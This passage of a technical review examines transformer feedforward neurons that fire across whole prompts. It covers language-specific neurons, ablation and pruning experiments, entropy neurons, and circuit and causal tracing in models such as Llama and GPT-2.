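Studies of multilingual models have identified thousands of neurons that fire mainly on one or two languages. Most use a score from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They measured the share $p_k$ of tokens in language $k$ on which a neuron's activation function has a positive output. Then they divided each share by the sum over all languages, to give $p'_k$, and calculated the entropy:

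$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k.$$

A low value means that most of the firing is concentrated in a few languages. Three invented neurons and seven languages illustrate the score:

| Neuron | Firing rate in French | Firing rate in each of the other six | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 5% | 1.01 |
| Y | 90% | 90% | 1.95 |
| Z | 0.9% | 0.05% | 1.01 |

X and Z have the same score even though Z almost never fires. To exclude neurons like Z, Tang and colleagues also required a minimum firing rate in at least one language. For Llama 2 70B, the minimum was 51.5%.

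A neuron can pass that threshold while inactive at nearly half of the positions in a French text, so a "language-specific" neuron does not necessarily fire across the whole prompt.

Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, about 23,000 in Llama 2 70B. English had 836 of them, while each of the other six languages had about 5,000 to 6,200. The seven counts add up to about 34,500, so a selected neuron belongs to 1.5 languages on average. Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons.

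The selected neurons are unevenly distributed over the model's 80 layers. The second layer has about 7,000, or 24% of its neurons, while layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, or 0.3%. The number then rises gradually, and each of the last four layers has more than 1,000, or at least 3.5%.

This need not conflict with the context neurons in Pythia's middle layers, because the two methods select neurons by different criteria. A neuron in the second layer that fires on every Chinese character would count as language-specific without using any context, because Chinese characters rarely occur in French or English. The test with "return" keeps the token the same, so a response to the token alone can't explain its result.

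The neurons in the last layers are more relevant to late stripes. According to Tang and colleagues, the last layers turn the model's internal content into tokens of the appropriate language. The right next token changes at almost every position, but in a French text it is nearly always French. A late neuron that makes French tokens more likely would therefore be useful throughout the text, even though most of what the late layers do varies from word to word.

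Neurons that fire very steadily on one language are often not specific to it. Tang and colleagues also tried selecting neurons that fire on more than 95% of a language's tokens. Silencing them did not affect that language much more than others, as one would expect if many of these neurons also fire on other languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) used an even stricter rule as a baseline, selecting neurons whose activation is above zero throughout every sentence of a language's dataset. This rule selected a relatively large number of neurons, some of which were shared between languages.

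This is the closest any of these studies comes to counting always-on neurons. A neuron qualifies even if its activation is barely above zero, so some of the selected neurons may be only weakly active.

### Where are language neurons in newer models?

*Language Arithmetics* (2025) found language neurons mostly in the later layers of Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo and Aya Expanse, without the strong early peak of older models. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) selected 1% of feedforward neurons for language and 1% for culture in four models, and found both kinds mostly in the upper layers. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not also language neurons, so late layers can respond to broad properties other than language.

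Researchers have not agreed on how language neurons are distributed across layers. *NeuronMoE* (2026) still summarises the earlier findings as a concentration in early and late layers, with very few language neurons in the middle. Arora and colleagues scored neurons on how well they distinguish target languages and found relevant neurons throughout the network. For English, neurons in layers 0, 15 and 31 all had an AUROC of 1, which means that their scores separated English from the other languages perfectly. A neuron in layer 26, whose description mentions French connectors and conjunctions, also had an AUROC of 1 for French. If that description is right, a neuron can identify the language of a text perfectly without firing at every word.

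Differences in how firing is defined may explain some of the disagreement. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distribution of a neuron's values in each language and groups languages whose distributions overlap. This method can select a neuron because its values are more negative in one language than in others. LAPE would treat neurons selected for their negative values as silent, but the study reports that some of them are important.

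All the LAPE studies select a set share or number of neurons, so their results can show where the most selective neurons are but not how many neurons are selective. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), for example, applied the LAPE score to programming languages and selected the same number of neurons for each. Still, the concentration of selected neurons in the later layers of several newer models is the best evidence for prompt-specific neurons near the output. This evidence concerns at most a few per cent of neurons, which usually respond to the language of the text rather than its topic.

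### What would an untrained model do?

A randomly initialised transformer has the same architecture as a trained model but has learned nothing. If it produced similar stripes, the presence and position of stripes in a trained model would not be evidence of learned computation.

Theory gives good reason to expect stripes in such a model, because attention averages over positions, which tends to make the vectors within a sequence more alike. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) proves that, for a simplified attention block with random weights, the expected cosine similarity between tokens of the same sequence rises with every layer and approaches 1. In tests on 2,000 sequences, the simplified block behaved much like standard self-attention. *Why "classic" Transformers are shallow and how to make them go deep* (2023) measured the same trend towards 1 in two transformers with default initial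 weights.

The effect on neurons is easy to estimate. Suppose all input vectors have the same length, every pair in a prompt has cosine similarity $\rho$, and the neurons have random input weights and no constant $b$. A neuron's inputs at different positions then follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. For 100 positions, the share of neurons with a positive input at every one is:

| Cosine similarity within the prompt | Neurons that fire at all 100 positions |
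|---|---|
| 0 | practically none |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 40% |
| 1 | 50% |

An equal share of neurons would be silent at every position. So an untrained model could have many stripes, with more of them in its late layers, even though it computes nothing useful.

Whether this happens in a particular model depends on how its developers set the initial weights. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) describes earlier theoretical work in which all the vectors in a sequence became nearly identical after 12 layers. Its own analysis shows that feedforward blocks counteract this convergence, and that with dropout (randomly setting some values to zero during training) the similarity settles below 1. Scaling down each block's output also keeps the vectors from becoming nearly identical.

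Measurements of neurons in untrained models are less direct. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) found that about 50% of ReLU values in Google's language model T5-Base were above zero before training, and far fewer were afterwards. The 50% figure is compatible with every row of the table above, because random neurons fire at half of all positions on average, no matter how similar the positions are.

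*Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports that in an untrained ReLU model, higher layers had more neurons that stayed at zero throughout the first training batch. Reversing the signs of such a neuron's input weights would make it fire at every token in the batch. If the weights are symmetric around zero and the constants start at zero, both versions of the neuron are equally likely, so higher layers should also have more neurons that always fire. The study did not count these neurons. They would also fire on all the different texts in the batch, so the result gives no estimate of how many neurons are prompt-specific.

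Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison of trained and random language models, though for a different purpose, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of versions with random weights, then asked another language model to explain the resulting latents. In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. A plausible description of a unit is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to compute what is described.

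The latents in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which is nearly the opposite of a stripe. In the trained models, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, but in the random models they did not. Random models could still have stripes, because an autoencoder can use a constant to represent a direction common to all vectors, leaving its latents to represent the rest. The study also examined residual-stream latents, not feedforward neurons. No published study seems to have counted the neurons that fire throughout a prompt in an untrained language model and compared the count with that for its trained version.

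### A comparison that would separate the explanations

The missing test needs only an open model and a few hundred texts. Pythia is convenient because its developers published the weights from before training. The experimenter selects pairs of English Wikipedia articles on the same topic, adds a third article on a different topic to each pair, and cuts every article to 512 tokens. The fourth text is a shuffled copy of the first article with the start marker left in place. Both the trained and the untrained model process all four texts.

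In each layer, the experimenter lists the neurons that fire at 95% or more of the positions, once with a threshold of zero on the activation and once with a higher one. It makes sense to leave out the first 50 positions, because stripes that depend on averaging over earlier tokens take a while to become solid. The table shows how the first article's stripes should compare with those in the other conditions:

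| Explanation | Second article, same topic | Shuffled copy | Article on another topic | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on neurons that training created | Same neurons | Same neurons | Same neurons | Few stripes |
| Topic, recognised from separate words | Mostly the same | Mostly the same | Mostly different | Few stripes |
| Topic, recognised from meaning that depends on word order | Mostly the same | Mostly different | Mostly different | Few stripes |
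| Architecture alone | Same overlap as in the untrained model | Same overlap as in the untrained model | Same overlap as in the untrained model | About as many stripes |

Different neurons may have different explanations. Suppose the first article has 200 stripes in some layer, and 150 of them also appear in a second article on the same topic, 140 in the shuffled copy and 60 in an article on another topic. If the 60 are among the 150, the other 90 appear to follow the topic. The 60 could be always on, or they could respond to English or to encyclopaedic prose. Testing a French article and a piece of code would help to distinguish these possibilities. The 50 stripes that are missing from the second article seem to depend on the particular article. Word order would matter little, since most stripes also appear in the shuffled copy.

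The untrained model's neurons need not correspond to the trained model's, so only the number of stripes and their overlap between texts can be compared. A useful second control would be a model in which each weight matrix is random but has the same mean and variance as its trained counterpart. Heap and colleagues found that models randomized this way resembled trained ones more closely than models with the original starting weights did, possibly because the size of the weights changes during training. If the number of stripes rose towards the last layers in both the trained and the random models, the rise would not be evidence that the trained model does anything special there.

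## What happens when the neurons are removed or altered

A neuron that fires at every position adds to the residual stream at every position, but the rest of the model may make little use of what it adds. Researchers test this with ablation and activation patching. In the largest such test, removing half of the models' feedforward neurons did modest damage when researchers used the prompt's activations to choose which half to keep. The late neurons with the best-tested effects mostly switch on and off within a text. One late neuron with a striking activation pattern has almost no effect on average performance.

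### What to put in the neuron's place

If a neuron has the values 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 at three positions, setting it to zero removes about $5\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ at each position, while setting it to its average of 5.0 changes its contribution by at most $0.1\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$. If zeroing the neuron harms the predictions but averaging it does not, the neuron acts as a constant bias.

When a neuron fires throughout some prompts but not others, it also matters which text the average comes from. The table compares three invented neurons, each with an average activation of 5 on this prompt. U is always active. V matches U on this prompt but is inactive on four out of five prompts. W fires only on the second token.

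| Neuron | Values in this prompt | Average over all text | Change if set to zero | Change if set to the average over all text | Change if set to the average over this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 | 5 | −4.9, −5.0, −5.1 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 |
| V | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 | 1 | −4.9, −5.0, −5.1 | −3.9, −4.0, −4.1 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 |
| W | 0, 15, 0 | 5 | 0, −15, 0 | 5, −10, 5 | 5, −10, 5 |

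Setting the neuron's activation to zero removes everything it contributes. Replacing the activation with its average over all text keeps the constant part, and replacing it with its average over the prompt also keeps whatever is specific to the prompt as a whole. If only zeroing does damage, the neuron looks like U. If the average over all text also does damage but the prompt average does not, the neuron carries information about the prompt, like V. Damage from all three suggests that the neuron carries information about particular tokens. It is safer to take the prompt average from another passage of the same document, because an average over the prompt itself gives early positions some information about later tokens.

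Setting V to its overall average of 1 can also cause problems, because V is always close to either 5 or 0 and the later layers may respond badly to a value they have never received. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) distinguishes two harmful effects of ablation: the model loses the information in the neuron, and it has to work with unfamiliar inputs. To reduce the second effect, the paper proposes "peak ablation", which sets a neuron to its most common value. This would be about 0 for V.

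One experiment compared ways of replacing the values of randomly chosen units inside attention blocks. The intact Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. With half of these units replaced, its accuracy was 51.3% under peak ablation, 49.7% with averages, 48.0% with zeros, and 18% to 27% with values taken from runs on random text. The methods ranked in the same order in OPT 1.3B but not in every model. In RoBERTa, with 90% of the units replaced, zeros did better than peak values.

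The choice between replacing a unit's value with zero and replacing it with its average probably matters more for always-on feedforward neurons than it did for the attention units. Most of the attention units had values centred near zero, so the two methods replaced them with almost the same number. For a neuron like U, the two replacements differ by 5.

With any of these methods, a small effect does not prove that a neuron was doing nothing, because other neurons may supply the same information. In that case, the damage appears only when an experimenter removes several of them together.

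### Removing half of the neurons

Dong and colleagues removed neurons on a much larger scale with GRIFFIN, the pruning method they built on flocking. The model first processes the prompt with all its neurons. GRIFFIN then scores neuron $j$ in each layer by the length of its column of relative activations:

$$s_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{S} \bar{Z}_{ij}^{\,2}}.$$

The method keeps the $k$ neurons with the highest scores and deletes the rest while the model generates its answer. Deleting a neuron has the same effect as setting its output to zero. The method needs no training and does not change how the model processes the prompt.

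A neuron can score high without firing throughout the prompt. If GRIFFIN kept three of the five neurons in the toy layer from the first section, it would keep N4, which fired at only one word. Half of a layer in Llama 2 7B is 5,504 neurons, far more than the handful that dominate the heatmaps. GRIFFIN's results therefore apply to the stronger half of each layer, not only to the neurons that form the stripes.

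The most informative test used news articles from XSum. Each prompt contained one article and its summary as an example, then a new article to summarise. The Rouge-1 score measures how many words the model's summary shares with the reference summary.

| Neurons in use while the model writes | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.15 | 26.86 |
| Half, chosen for each prompt (GRIFFIN) | 24.75 | 25.86 |
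| Half, fixed, chosen from the whole dataset | 23.28 | 22.48 |
| Half, fixed, chosen from the example article | 21.11 | 19.76 |
| Half, fixed, chosen by the size of the input weights | 9.71 | 1.49 |

The method in the last row chooses neurons without using their activations, and the model nearly loses its ability to summarise, so it matters a great deal which half remains. The method in the fourth row computes GRIFFIN's scores on a different article from the one the model has to summarise, and Llama loses 6.0 points instead of 2.4. That comparison slightly favours GRIFFIN, because its prompt includes the new article as well as the example, which gives it more text for scoring the neurons.

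The selection from the whole dataset doesn't have this problem, since it draws on far more text than any single prompt. When combining prompts, Dong and colleagues divide each prompt's scores by $\sqrt{S}$ so that long prompts don't get more weight. (A neuron with the same relative activation $a$ at every position scores $a\sqrt{S}$.) GRIFFIN still beats this selection by 1.5 points on Llama and 3.4 on Gemma. The activations on a particular article therefore help predict which neurons the model needs to summarise it. This is good evidence that the differences between prompts in the heatmaps matter for the output.

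However, the fixed selection from the whole dataset keeps 86% of Llama's full score and 84% of Gemma's, so much of the useful half seems to be the same for most articles. This shared part would include always-on neurons, but also any neurons that respond to English or to news reports, because XSum contains only English news reports. A similar comparison across languages and kinds of text would separate these groups.

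When 16 prompts shared one selection of neurons, the scores fell only to 23.75 for Llama and 24.37 for Gemma, still above those for the fixed selections. On other tasks, the effect of pruning varied. Llama 2 7B's F1 score barely changed on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, falling from 77.35 to 77.18. Gemma 7B's score on questions about scientific papers fell from 30.78 to 27.37. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.71% to 73.15%, even though only the last token of each question went through the pruned layers.

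GRIFFIN deletes the same share of neurons from every layer, so these scores combine damage from all depths and don't show whether late layers are special. Pruning only the last third of layers, then only the middle third, would show where the choice of neurons matters most. Replacing each deleted neuron's activation with its average would also show how much of the damage comes from losing that average activation.

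The tests also used models from 2022 to 2024 and mostly short answers. Dong and colleagues found on WikiText that the pruned model stays closer to the full one when the prompt is longer and the continuation shorter. Consistent with this, Sattarifard and colleagues later observed that the ranking of neurons drifts over a long answer. Long chains of mathematical reasoning seem to be harder for such methods. Dong, Acun and colleagues reported in 2025 that efficient inference methods that work well on language tasks often seriously reduce performance on mathematics, and they recovered much of the loss by training roughly 1% additional parameters. Their result suggests that the neurons that fire strongly on a prompt may not be enough for everything the model writes afterwards, but it does not show which layers the missing neurons were in.

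### Late neurons with tested effects

Neuron 892 in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, promotes a single token, " an". On a prompt about picking an apple, the model predicts " an", but changing "apple" to "lemon" makes it predict " a". Copying the neuron's value from the apple run into the lemon run, a method called activation patching, restores 50% of the original preference for " an" over " a". Copying the values of the whole feedforward layer restores 49%, so on this prompt the layer's other neurons contribute nothing on balance.

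The neuron behaves similarly beyond that one pair of prompts, on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher its activation, the more often " an" is the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always is. The neuron's output vector also points strongly towards the model's representation of " an". The neuron is most active just before that word, which is the top prediction only about 1,500 times in the 10 million tokens. So a neuron can matter a great deal to a late layer's output while being strongly active at very few positions.

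Other late neurons affect the model's confidence without favouring any particular word. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, searched the final layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with large output weights that barely change the relative scores of possible next tokens. Such neurons looked puzzling because training penalises large weights and should shrink useless ones. Gurnee and colleagues had named them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

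Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation, which rescales the residual-stream vector before the model converts it into a score, or logit, for each token. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the vector's 768 directions have hardly any effect on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these. Their output still lengthens the vector, so normalisation shrinks its components in the other directions more.

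Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 4. The total length becomes 5, so after rescaling, the part that affects the logits is 3/5 as large as it would have been without the neuron. If the top token was 5 logits ahead of its only serious competitor, it is now 3 ahead. Its probability falls from 99.3% to 95.3%, but it remains the top prediction.

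To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average. If $n_i$ is the neuron's value and $\bar{n}_i$ its average, the final vector becomes

$$\mathbf{x}_{-i} = \mathbf{x} + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{(i)}.$$

They measured how much this changed the model's loss, which is higher when the correct next token has a lower probability. They then repeated the measurement with the scale of the final normalisation held at its original value. Over 25,600 tokens of web text, holding the scale fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

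Earlier researchers had speculated that neurons of this kind act as biases, adding a constant to the residual stream. The ablation also tests whether entropy neurons do only that. If a neuron's value were constant, $\bar{n}_i - n_i$ would be zero and the ablation would have no effect. Because ablating entropy neurons does have an effect, their values must vary between tokens, although they may also have a constant part, which this method cannot detect.

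Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In the final layer of Llama, ablating some of them changed the entropy noticeably but usually left the top prediction the same. When a text repeats an earlier passage, entropy neurons make the model less confident, which limits the loss if the repetition stops. Such a neuron might stay active throughout a very repetitive prompt. It would then look like a stripe in the last layer, and it would moderate the model's confidence with little effect on which token ranks first.

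The same study found a second group, token frequency neurons, in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which the model's predictions tend to resemble when it is uncertain. Like entropy neurons, they could be useful at many positions in any kind of text, so they seem more likely to fire often than neurons that promote one word.

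### Activation patterns that do not control the output

Neuron 2123 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, one of the six entropy neurons, also has one of the most regular activation patterns in that model. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) compared the output of the last feedforward block with the best linear approximation to it. N2123 fired on only 0.4% of tokens in the quarter where the approximation worked best, and on 80.7% of tokens in the 5% where it worked worst. Seven other neurons did the opposite, firing on most tokens where the approximation worked well and not firing where it worked poorly.

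N2123 fired on 0.5% of tokens when all seven of these "consensus" neurons fired, and on 94.7% when none of them did. This relationship was absent in an untrained copy of the model. In the trained model, none of 1,000 random choices of seven frequently firing neurons and one infrequently firing neuron produced as large a difference, so firing frequency alone does not explain the pattern.

Setting N2123 to zero changes the model's perplexity by less than 0.1%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower values mean better predictions. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh therefore compares N2123 to a vote counter. Its activation indicates how the layer is processing a token, but it does not switch the layer from one kind of processing to another.

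This result seems to conflict with the effect Stolfo and colleagues measured because the two studies summarise the changes differently. Stolfo and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.02 on half of the tokens and lowers it by 0.02 on the other half, the average absolute change is 0.02, but the perplexity stays the same. Adjusting confidence produces such changes, because lower confidence reduces the loss when the model is wrong and raises it when the model is right. So N2123 probably affects individual predictions, even though it doesn't control how the layer works.

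Balogh also removed larger groups of neurons that are active when N2123 is. A core group of five, including N2123, accounts for 54% of the size of the block's output on these tokens, but zeroing all five raises perplexity by only 0.2%. Another ten neurons account for 23%, and zeroing them raises perplexity by 1.3%. The size of a neuron's output is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depend on it.

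Balogh describes the core group's contribution as a constant offset that the residual stream already supplies. Removing the group may also have little average effect because three of its five neurons are on Stolfo and colleagues' list of entropy neurons, so much of their output should go in directions that hardly affect the logits. The average combines a 2.4% rise in perplexity on tokens where few of the consensus neurons fire with a 0.4% fall where most of them do.

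The seven consensus neurons come close to firing across a whole prompt. Each fires on between 79% and 91% of tokens, among the highest rates for any late-layer neurons that anyone has described individually. They tend not to fire at paragraph breaks and rare word fragments, so their activity across a prompt should have gaps. All seven fire together on 38% of tokens. Removing the entire feedforward block has the least effect on those tokens, raising perplexity by 10.1%, compared with 43.3% on tokens where none of the seven fires.

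Where all seven neurons fire, the block lowers the probability of the correct token by 0.020 on average. This is compatible with the 10.1% figure because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability, so a few tokens that become very unlikely can outweigh many small improvements. Both results come from changing the whole block, so they do not measure what the seven neurons do individually. They are still a clear example of a late layer that contributes least where its activity is most widespread.

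The evidence comes from one small model and Wikipedia text. Balogh's two preprints also disagree about how often N2123 fires. At a threshold of 0.1, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* reports 11.3% of tokens and *Darkness Visible* reports 70.9%. Only the second count uses absolute values, which may explain part of the gap. It doesn't explain the cluster of values near 0.3, which both counts should include. The choice of threshold affects the description of N2123 as a rare exception but not the ablation results.

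Impairing a group of neurons associated with a topic can also hurt the model's performance on other topics just as much. One informal experiment impaired clusters linked to athletes or to toxic comments, which made up 2% to 3% of the units in each layer. The experimenter added random noise to the units' values or scaled them down, then tested how well the model predicted keywords from several topics. Performance fell smoothly as the impairment increased, but it fell no more on the cluster's own topic than on the others. If the clusters had contained what the model needed specifically for that topic, performance on it should have fallen more. However, the experimenter did not find the clusters by looking for neurons that fire across a whole prompt, and may have added the noise to the block's output instead of its hidden neurons. The result is a reason to test topic labels, but it is not evidence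 that prompt-specific neurons have no topic-specific effect.

### Tracing a circuit through individual neurons

Whereas the tests so far start with a neuron or a group of neurons and examine what it does, Arora and colleagues started with a behaviour and searched the whole model for the neurons responsible. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has".

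Ablating every neuron separately would take too long, so they estimated each neuron's importance from a gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the neuron's value. They compared each sentence with a version in which the subject was singular instead of plural, or the reverse. If $v$ is the neuron's value on the original sentence, $v'$ its value on the altered one and $m$ the model's preference for the correct verb form, the score is

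$$\text{score} = (v - v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

The gradient comes from a copy of the model with its nonlinear steps replaced by linear ones, but the final tests use the original model.

The researchers then kept the neurons with the highest scores and set all the others to their averages. They measured the result as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything averaged})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything averaged})}.$$

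If the right verb form leads the wrong one by 4 logits in the full model, 3.8 in the circuit and 0 in the fully averaged model, faithfulness is 95%. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. When the researchers instead averaged only those 200, the right form's lead almost disappeared.

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feedforward neurons, and this method counts each of them separately at every position, so 200 is a tiny fraction of the total. The others still contribute their averages, including any constant that an always-on neuron adds, so the result does not show that the model could do without them. GRIFFIN deletes neurons outright, which is one reason its figure of half the neurons is not comparable with the 200 here.

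The score also doesn't measure the effect of values that stay constant. A neuron with a value of 5 on both versions of a sentence has $v - v' = 0$, so its score is zero however strongly the output responds to it. A prompt-specific neuron that responds to English also scores zero, because both versions are in English. Arora and colleagues tried a variant that compares each neuron with zero instead of its value on a second sentence, so a constant value of 5 can produce a high score. Neurons still gave small circuits, even when the researchers replaced the neurons outside the circuit with zeros.

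The important neurons were spread across the model's layers, but their roles depended on their position in the sentence. In the "secretaries" sentences, the important neurons at the subject and the preposition after it were mostly in the middle layers and tracked whether the noun was singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, most were in the final few layers and related to the form of the verb. This is partly because a neuron in the last layer can affect only the prediction at its own position, since no later attention step can move its output to other positions.

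A few neurons were important at several positions. For example, neuron 12056 in layer 19, which responds to plural subjects, was important at the subject, the preposition and the last noun. The attribution suggests that its values at those positions contribute to the choice of verb. Such a neuron might show up as a stripe of activity across part of a sentence.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. After excluding 12 neurons by hand, they used automatic tracing to find 257 others with high scores. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the neurons' values up or down changed the model's top prediction. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named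 the capitals of other states.

Only five of the 23 neurons are in the last ten of the model's 32 layers, and all five belong to the "say a capital" and "say Austin" groups, which promote the answer. One of them, neuron 8079 in layer 23, responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers multiplied its value by factors between 0 and 2 on 50 similar questions. For most of them, changing this neuron alone was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state's name.

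## What the patterns show about where computation occurs

Locating a computation in a model means naming a layer, a position in the prompt and a set of neurons. The subject–verb circuit in Llama 3.1 8B came close to supplying all three. A stripe identifies only a neuron and its layer, and the model may not use what that neuron writes. Because the neuron is active at every position, the stripe does not show which positions matter. In the last layer, however, the architecture allows only the neuron's output at the final position to affect the prediction of the token that follows the prompt.

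### Large values with little effect

The model predicts the token after the prompt from the residual-stream vector at the final position. If that position is $n$ and the model has $L$ layers, the logits are, apart from the final normalisation,

$$\Big(\mathbf{x}_n + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbf{a}_n^{(l)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbf{m}_n^{(l)}\Big)\, W_U,$$

as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* derives. Here $\mathbf{x}_n$ is the starting vector of the last token, and the matrix $W_U$ turns a vector into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. A neuron with value $z$ at that position therefore adds $z\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathbf{u})$ directly to a token's logit, where $\mathbf{u}$ is that token's column of $W_U$. An activation plot shows only $z$.

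Suppose a prompt asks for the word after "apple, banana, cherry", and four invented neurons have these values at its final position:

| Neuron | Value | Change in the lead of "mango" over "peach" per unit | Direct contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| G | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| H | 6 | 0.5 | 3, which a later neuron cancels |
| J | 5 on every prompt | 0.4 | 2 on every prompt |

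All four neurons could be stripes. G matters far more than F, but F would stand out in most plots and G might be invisible, depending on the colour scale. H makes a large contribution, but a neuron in a later layer subtracts the same amount, so the prediction is the same as if neither had fired. J raises the score for "mango" whatever the text is about, so it can't explain why the model predicts a fruit here and a weekday after "Monday, Tuesday". The table covers only direct contributions, but a neuron can also affect the prediction indirectly by changing what later layers write.

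### Which neuron values can reach the prediction?

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes the model's calculation as a grid of vectors $\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)}$, one for each position $i$ and layer $l$. The model computes its prediction from $\mathbf{h}_T^{(L)}$, the vector at the final position $T$ after the last layer $L$.

Only attention moves information between positions, which limits how a late neuron can affect predictions at other positions. A last-layer neuron at an earlier position $i$ adds to $\mathbf{h}_i^{(L)}$, but no attention block follows to move that addition to position $T$, so the neuron has no effect on the prediction there, however large its value. One layer earlier, the neuron's output enters $\mathbf{h}_i^{(L-1)}$, which the last layer's attention can read. That attention block is the only path from the neuron's value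 at position $i$ to the prediction at position $T$.

The connections multiply further down. A route can be described by the position at which the information stands after each later layer. It can stay where it is or move forward, but it must be at position $T$ by the end. If it has $d$ positions to cover and $k$ attention blocks still to come, with $k$ at least 1, the number of routes is

$$\binom{d+k-1}{d}.$$

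For a 12-layer model and a ten-token prompt, this gives:

| Layer of the neuron | Attention blocks still to come | Routes from position 1 to the prediction after token 10 | Routes from position 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 55 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2,002 | 6 |
| 1 | 11 | 92,378 | 11 |

For example, layer 11's attention can move information from position 1 in layer 10 to any of the nine later positions, or the information can stay at position 1. Layer 12's attention then has to move it to position 10, unless it is already there. There can be no effect without a route, but the number of routes doesn't measure the strength of an effect, since the model may use none of them.

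GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and its last layer has 30,720 neuron values on a ten-token prompt. Only the 3,072 at the final position can affect the next token, so a program could skip the last feedforward block at the other nine positions and get exactly the same answer. The skipped values wouldn't affect a long continuation either, because no attention block uses the last layer's output.

This undermines the GPT-J blog post's suggestion that stripes in the last layer may be a sign of logical deduction there. Only the value at the final position of each stripe could have contributed to "mango". The last layer may still do something important at that position, but the activity at "apple" and "banana" is not evidence that it does.

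### Late layers predict a token at every position

Training partly explains why neurons are active across a whole last-layer stripe when most of it has no effect on the answer. During training, the model has to predict the next token at every position of a text, using the same weights each time. It makes the same calculation when it processes a prompt, although a user needs only the prediction at the end. For example, the late layers at position 4 help predict the fifth token, which is already in the prompt. A stripe across ten positions of the last layer can therefore contribute to ten separate predictions, nine of which nobody uses.

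Researchers can see these unused predictions with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate vector into logits as if it were the final one. *Future Lens* (2023) describes the lens as a way to see early next-token predictions at every layer and token.

An experiment with small models suggests that these predictions take up some of the late layers' capacity. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, trained some models to predict both the questions and answers of mathematics problems, and others to predict only the answers. The models trained only on answers used more of their layers when processing the answer. The researchers think this is probably because these models did not have to use capacity to predict the words of the question, which are hard to guess. They examined only four problems this way, so the result is suggestive at best.

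### Tracing a fact from the subject to the answer

The best-known evidence on the roles of layers and positions comes from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The model has 48 layers. They ran it three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer, "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one vector to its value from the first run. The indirect effect of that vector is

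$$\text{IE} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise, one vector restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise}).$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, almost half. Most of this effect seems to come from the feedforward blocks, since restoring their outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

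In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a vector at the subject token but kept that token's feedforward outputs in later layers at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring higher ones worked nearly as well as before. The answer must therefore depend on what the middle feedforward layers do to the subject's vector. Meng and colleagues propose that these layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

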